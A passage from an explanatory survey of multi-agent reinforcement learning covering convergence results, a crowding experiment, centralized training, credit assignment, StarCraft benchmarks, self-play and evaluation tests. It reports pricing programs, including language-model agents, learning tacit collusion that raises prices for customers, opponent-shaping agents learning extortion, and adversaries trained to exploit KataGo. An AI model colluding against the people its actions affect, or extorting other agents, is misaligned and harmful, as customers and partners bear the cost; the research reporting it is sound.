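- A policy-gradient method similar to REINFORCE updates the policies between episodes. Each agent sees only the states, its own actions and its own rewards. The error shrinks at least as fast as one over the cube root of the number of episodes.

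Ignoring constants, the policy-gradient method needs about 1,000 episodes for an error of 0.1 and a million for 0.01. The number of episodes grows with the cube of 1/error, and that exponent stays the same however far ahead the agents look. This is far better than Yorulmaz and colleagues' rate, but the guarantee is weaker because it covers changing only one action at a time, with everyone then returning to the current policy, while theirs covers any alternative plan for the whole episode. D'Andrea and Light say nobody knows whether independent learners in a continuous run can always achieve low regret against a fixed alternative policy.

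In some large groups, the weaker guarantee implies a stronger one. If the next state depends smoothly on everyone's combined behaviour, and each agent has only a small share of the influence, the agents' average behaviour is close to a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the number of agents. Road traffic is a typical case, because one car among thousands hardly affects congestion. This doesn't contradict the hardness results, which concern games where a single player can strongly affect the next state.

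All these guarantees are for agents that store a separate entry for every state, so they don't cover neural networks.

### An experiment with crowding

In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) tested how crowding affects Q-learning agents with neural networks. The agents moved around a square grid, and each received a reward of 1 for reaching a single shared goal and a small penalty for every step. The grids were 8 to 32 squares wide, with agents on 3 to 50 per cent of the squares, so groups ranged from 2 to 288 agents. Yamaguchi trained each of 19 combinations of grid size and density 50 times, for up to 1,500 episodes, and measured how often all the agents reached the goal.

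Success was high only on small grids with few agents. As density increased, success fell sharply towards zero on grids of every size. At the same density, success was also lower on larger grids. In a range of conditions between success and failure, the agents repeatedly learned to arrive together, lost the ability and then recovered it.

Yamaguchi attributes this pattern to drift in the decision process each agent faces as the others learn. She estimated the drift by measuring how much the errors in the agents' value estimates varied. Her explanation fits the unstable middle range, where the variation stayed high or kept growing. It fits the most crowded grids less well, because there the estimated drift weakened while the network updates became very noisy.

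Part of the decline also comes from the measure of success, which requires every agent to reach the goal. If each agent did so 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two agents would both succeed in 90 per cent of episodes, but 32 agents would all succeed in only 19 per cent. Episodes also ended once the group's total reward reached 80 per cent of the number of agents. In a large group, this can happen before the last agents arrive, and if the same rule applied during testing, those episodes would count as failures.

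The agents were also not fully independent, because they shared one network and one store of experience and differed only in an identity number that each received as input. When Yamaguchi removed these numbers, success no longer depended on density, but the agents never learned to coordinate well. She concludes that small differences between agents cause the drift. However, even without identity numbers, every agent's behaviour changes whenever the shared network changes, so no agent has a fixed environment.

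The experiment is good evidence that this type of learner fails in crowds, but it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the other agents' learning and how much from congestion. Fixing the policies of all agents except one, at the same density, would separate the two.

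## Training and testing an agent among other learners

A designer's options depend on who controls the other learners. A company that owns every robot in a town can train them together. A designer who expects an adversary can only train and test the agent against imitations of that adversary. If the other agents belong to people with partly different aims, the designer has to consider what those agents will learn from the behaviour of the designer's own agent.

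### When the designer controls every agent

A single program that chose every robot's action would turn the problem back into a single-agent one, but it would need constant contact with all the robots, and ten robots with five actions each have almost 10 million joint actions. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the most common compromise. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning program may use any information, including every robot's observations and policy. After deployment, each robot acts only on its own observations.

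In some methods, each robot learns its own action values, and the program combines them into an estimate of the team's return. VDN adds the values. QMIX combines them with a network in which a rise in one robot's value can never lower the total, so if each robot picks its own best action, the team gets the joint action with the highest estimated total. Because of this restriction, QMIX can't represent some games accurately. In the earlier game where two agents earned 10 by both picking option 1, option 1 is better for A if B picks option 1, and option 2 is better for A if B picks option 2, but no QMIX total can express both preferences.

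The other family uses a central critic, a network that estimates the team's return from the full state, to help train each robot's policy. The program discards the critic after training. MAPPO, a multi-agent version of the policy-gradient method PPO, works this way.

A central critic doesn't solve every coordination problem. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that it has no theoretical advantage over separate critics in producing cooperation, although its values may be easier to learn. A game from Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, helps show why. Two agents earn 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and 0 otherwise. If each chooses $a$ 30 per cent of the time, then choosing $a$ earns the other agent 0.6 on average, while choosing $b$ earns 0.7. Even a perfect critic would give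 these values, so both agents drift towards $b$ and end up earning 1 instead of 2.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a strong enough bonus for random behaviour can prevent this. The bonus pulls both agents towards choosing each option half the time, and at that point $a$ is worth 1 and $b$ only 0.5. However, it also keeps the agents acting partly at random.

### Credit for a shared reward

When a team shares one reward, a robot that did nothing useful receives the same number as one that did all the work. A difference reward corrects this by subtracting what the team would have earned without the agent's contribution:

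$$D_i = r(s, a) - r(s, a_{-i}, c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is a default action, such as doing nothing. If the team delivers 10 parcels and would have delivered 6 without robot A, A's difference reward is 4. If two robots both make a trip to deliver the same order, neither gets a reward for the trip, which discourages duplication. The method works badly when a job needs several agents at once. If a crate takes three robots to lift and only two arrive, each gets a difference reward of 0, so neither learns that arriving was useful.

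The second term describes something that didn't happen, so the designer has to simulate or estimate it. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced COMA, which estimates the term with a central critic. An agent's credit is the predicted return of its action minus the average predicted return over all its possible actions, weighted by their probabilities under its policy.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) compares two ways of assigning credit to individual agents, difference rewards computed by replay and a COMA-style critic. Eight agents, a mix of ground crews, bulldozers and aircraft, fight a simulated fire. The simulator can return to any moment and replay it without one agent's contribution, using the same random events. With MAPPO as the learner and a shared reward, the average burn score was 26.6 per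 cent (lower is better). Difference rewards from replay reduced it to 20.9 per cent, while credit from the COMA-style critic did no better than the shared reward.

The critics seemed accurate by the usual standard, explaining about 90 per cent of the variation in the team's return. But the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large, and they ranked the actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft. This can happen because one action has little effect on the team's return. If the wind can change the final score by 20 points and one agent's choice can change it by 0.1, a critic can predict the score well and still be wrong about the choice. A designer whose simulator can replay a step should therefore consider running the extra simulation.

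*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same idea to teams of language models, scoring each model by how the joint result changes when that model is removed.

### Do simple independent learners do as well?

Much of the evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which each agent controls one army unit and the team fights the game's built-in opponent. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that independent PPO matched or beat the leading centralised methods on several hard maps, although independent learners should struggle because each one's environment changes as its teammates learn. On one of these maps, "corridor", independent PPO won 80 per cent of games, while the published result for MAPPO was zero.

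*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) then compared both methods with QMIX on 23 maps. The table shows median win rates on four of the harder maps.

| Map | Independent PPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (6 units against 24) | 98% | 100% | 84% |
| 5 against 6 | 88% | 89% | 76% |
| 6 against 8 | 84% | 88% | 9% |
| 27 against 30 | 70% | 94% | 39% |

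MAPPO's win rate on the corridor map rose from 0 to 100 per cent between the two studies, a much larger difference than that between MAPPO and independent PPO. Such comparisons therefore depend heavily on how well each team implements the methods.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues think that clipping lets independent PPO cope with teammates that are also learning. Once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction, here 20 per cent, clipping removes the incentive to move it further in that update. An action at 50 per cent, for example, gets no further push beyond 60 per cent. This may prevent large policy changes that would disrupt teammates. Without clipping, performance was poor on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate did not have the same benefit.

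Also, although the agents were called independent, they shared network weights and a team reward. The results therefore don't show that robots from rival companies could learn separately on the same street.

The StarCraft maps were also a weak test of coordination. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that saw only the time step and their own identity number. These agents still won often on many maps, so a memorised sequence of moves was enough on those maps. Their new benchmark, *SMACv2*, randomises teams and starting positions, and such agents fail on it. MAPPO and independent PPO still performed almost identically, and QMIX was generally somewhat better than MAPPO.

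A central critic helps more when agents need information that they can't see. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. Yu and colleagues report that independent PPO and MAPPO both scored about 24 out of 25 with two players, but with five players independent PPO averaged 20.8 and MAPPO 23.0. Lee, Oh and Lee built battle scenarios to test this in *TABX* (2026). The central critic estimated values much more accurately where enemies were hidden at first, but had little or no advantage where each agent could see enough. Independent PPO won more often in three of the eight scenarios. *A Gamified Framework for Conflict-Driven Design* (2026) reports that MAPPO learned faster and earned more than independent learners in a board game.

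Independent PPO is therefore a sensible first method to try for a cooperative team. A central critic is worth adding when one robot's best action depends on something only another robot can observe.

### Preparing for an adversary

A designer who doesn't control the opponent can train the agent against copies of itself, which is called self-play. The opponent improves along with the agent, so it is never much weaker or stronger than the agent. AlphaZero learned its games this way.

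Self-play can cycle when no strategy beats all others. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always learns to beat its latest version moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. One remedy is to keep a population of past versions. For example, policy-space response oracles repeatedly computes an equilibrium mixture of the strategies found so far, trains a new strategy against that mixture and adds it to the population. Starting from rock, it adds paper and then scissors. The equilibrium is then to play each a third of the time, which no strategy can beat on average.

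Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat DeepMind's AlphaStar as a large-scale example of population training. AlphaStar trained in a league of opponents, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The main agents played themselves and past versions, while specialised "exploiters" trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league. AlphaStar ended up ranked above 99.8 per cent of the game's active human players.

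An agent that plays well against strong opponents can still lose to unusual ones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly through self-play. They kept KataGo fixed and trained an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which KataGo failed to defend until it was too late.

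The adversary beat KataGo, but human amateurs could beat the adversary at ordinary Go. KataGo beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Human experts also learned the adversary's strategy and used it to beat several top Go programs without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, alternating between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and using a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring. Go has simple rules and a perfect simulator, so defending a delivery robot against hostile drivers is likely to be harder.

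### Influencing how others learn

Most encounters in traffic or trade mix cooperation and conflict. An agent can start by modelling the others, which means estimating their policies from their actions. At the narrow bridge, rushing is the better choice if the other robot slows more than two thirds of the time, so a robot that has seen it slow on eight days out of ten should rush.

This fails against a robot that responds to what it sees, like the earlier one that copied the first robot's last move. After ten days of slowing, the first robot predicts that the other will slow again, and rushes. It earns 7 once, then 0 for six days in a row while its estimate falls below two thirds.

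Opponent shaping includes the other agent's learning in the calculation. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced an early version, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. The first agent chooses its parameters $\theta_1$ to do well after the other agent's next learning step:

$$\max_{\theta_1}\; V_1\big(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)\big)$$

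Here $\eta$ is the other agent's step size. In matching pennies, where ordinary gradient learners spiral outwards, the first player's reward is $4xy$ and the second player's next step changes $y$ by $-4\eta x$. The first player therefore maximises

$$4x(y - 4\eta x) = 4xy - 16\eta x^2$$

The new term penalises moving away from one half, because the opponent would learn to exploit the deviation. If both players use this term with step sizes of 0.05, the squared distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 11 per cent per step. Players who start at a distance of 0.1 are within 0.001 after 82 steps, whereas the ordinary learners were 0.5 away. But each player needs to know the other's reward function, so this is not one of the uncoupled rules that Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem covers.

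The best-known test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The rewards in each round are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other agent does. In a repeated game, an agent can make cooperation worthwhile for the other by copying its last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent playing against tit-for-tat gets a return of −20 if it always cooperates and −38 if it always defects. Foerster and colleagues found that ordinary learners usually ended up defecting and averaged about −2 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned something like tit-for-tat and averaged about −1.1.

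LOLA's results depend on how the designer represents the policy, even when the behaviour is the same. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2022) introduced POLA, which reduces this problem. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) instead treats each episode as one move in a longer game, during which the opponent keeps learning. The shaping agent can then learn by trial and error how its behaviour changes the opponent, without calculating the opponent's gradients.

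Two opponent-shaping agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Against an ordinary learner, however, an agent using the same method learned extortion, a strategy that makes cooperating the victim's best response but gives the extorter most of the benefit. Opponent shaping therefore serves the agent that uses it, and leads to cooperation only when the other agent is harder to exploit.

### Sensible rewards, bad joint outcomes

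Rewarding a pricing program for profit is sensible for a single shop, but may leave customers worse off when every shop does it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simulated firms set prices by Q-learning. Each program chose from 15 prices, remembered only the last round's prices and had no way to communicate.

The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. Their profits were typically 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, which made high prices stable.

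Later work has questioned how far this result extends:

- **Speed.** Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that the algorithm gives no immediate reason for alarm. Learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change an hour, 500,000 rounds would take 57 years.
- **Feedback.** Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that prices fell to about the competitive level when the programs also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged, using what those prices would have earned.
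- **Familiar rivals.** Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, moved trained programs to new settings with unfamiliar rivals. Collusion consistently broke down, although it survived when the programs had fewer strategies to choose from.

The objection about speed applies less to language models. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents built on these models quickly reached high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The simulations show that collusion without communication is possible, but they don't measure how common it is in real markets.

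Changing the rewards can also encourage cooperation that the designer wants. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that many such schemes use incentives of fixed size. In the prisoner's dilemma above, one earlier scheme, MATE, needs incentives of at least 1. If all rewards become ten times larger, it needs at least 10, although the dilemma is otherwise the same.

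The DRIVE method transfers reward between agents according to the difference in what they earn. If one agent defects and earns 0 while the other earns −3, the defector gives the other agent the difference of 3. The defector ends up with −3 and its victim with 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. The size of the transfer changes with the rewards. In simulated dilemmas with up to 12 agents, DRIVE kept its agents cooperating as the rewards changed, apart from brief dips when the rewards came close to zero, while MATE deteriorated in most cases.

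These tests rescaled or shifted everyone's rewards in the same way, so the best behaviour for the group never changed. DRIVE also relies on agents reporting their rewards truthfully, and a false report can lead to an agent being punished even though it cooperated. One company could enforce truthful reporting among its own robots, but rival companies would need an agreement and a way to check compliance.

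Agents can reach bad joint outcomes even when they aren't learning. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied language models that shared resources on behalf of different users. The agents followed prompts and could respond to messages, but they were not trained during the study. It left training them to consider the whole group to future work. When several researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 64 per cent for a single agent serving everyone. The teams achieved 7 per cent when they had no way to communicate.

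In some cases, better instructions were enough. In a simulated clinic, telling the agents to book urgent patients directly and to act on information from other callers raised the Opus team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3 per cent.

Another problem is that identical agents tend to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two options. Groups using a model called Sol completed 6.0 tasks on average. Giving each agent a different number raised the average to 7.25, while giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.1. Yamaguchi's grid agents also did not coordinate well without their identity numbers.

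### Tests that training reward cannot replace

An agent's training reward reflects how well it does with its training partners. To learn more, a designer has to change the partners or measure something else.

**Unfamiliar partners.** The designer can train several teams separately and then mix their members. Suppose two of four teams learn to pass on the left and two on the right. Each team works perfectly with its own members, but only a third of the pairings between different teams work. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) found that Hanabi agents scoring about 24 out of 25 with their training partners averaged less than 3 with partners from other training runs.

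To test the agent against an exploiting opponent, the designer freezes the agent and trains an attacker whose reward is the agent's loss, as in the Go experiments. A successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the agent is robust, because a different attacker might have succeeded. The designer should therefore repeat the search with new attackers after adding each defence.

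To test how an agent handles a sudden change of partner, the designer replaces a partner's policy without warning partway through a run and measures the drop in reward and the time to recovery. Some changes should be improvements, as in the earlier tests with two routes. For example, other drivers might begin to yield. Monitoring the team's reward may detect the change too slowly. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) report that their detector took about 250 episodes on average to register a change in the task. They did not test changes of partner.

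To measure the **welfare of the whole group**, the designer adds up everyone's results and also looks at the worst-off member. The group has to include people who are affected but have no agent of their own. For example, Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs look like a success if the group includes only the firms, but a failure if it also includes the customers.

The tests that matter depend on the agent's purpose. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2007) complained in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that researchers often left the purpose unclear. They distinguished five purposes: computing equilibria, describing how people learn, finding learning rules that nobody would want to abandon, helping a team to cooperate, and earning high rewards among agents with other aims.

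| Test | Goal it serves |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar partners | Cooperating with agents that someone else designed |
| Exploiting opponent | Computing an equilibrium, or staying safe from an adversary |
| Sudden change of partner | Earning high rewards while others change |
| Welfare of the whole group | Achieving a good result for everyone affected |

The other two purposes need different evidence. A model of how people learn has to match records of human behaviour. To test whether agents have a reason to abandon a learning rule, a designer can switch one agent to another rule and see whether it gains. Ordinary gradient learning fails this test in the prisoner's dilemma because an agent that switches to opponent shaping can extort the rest.
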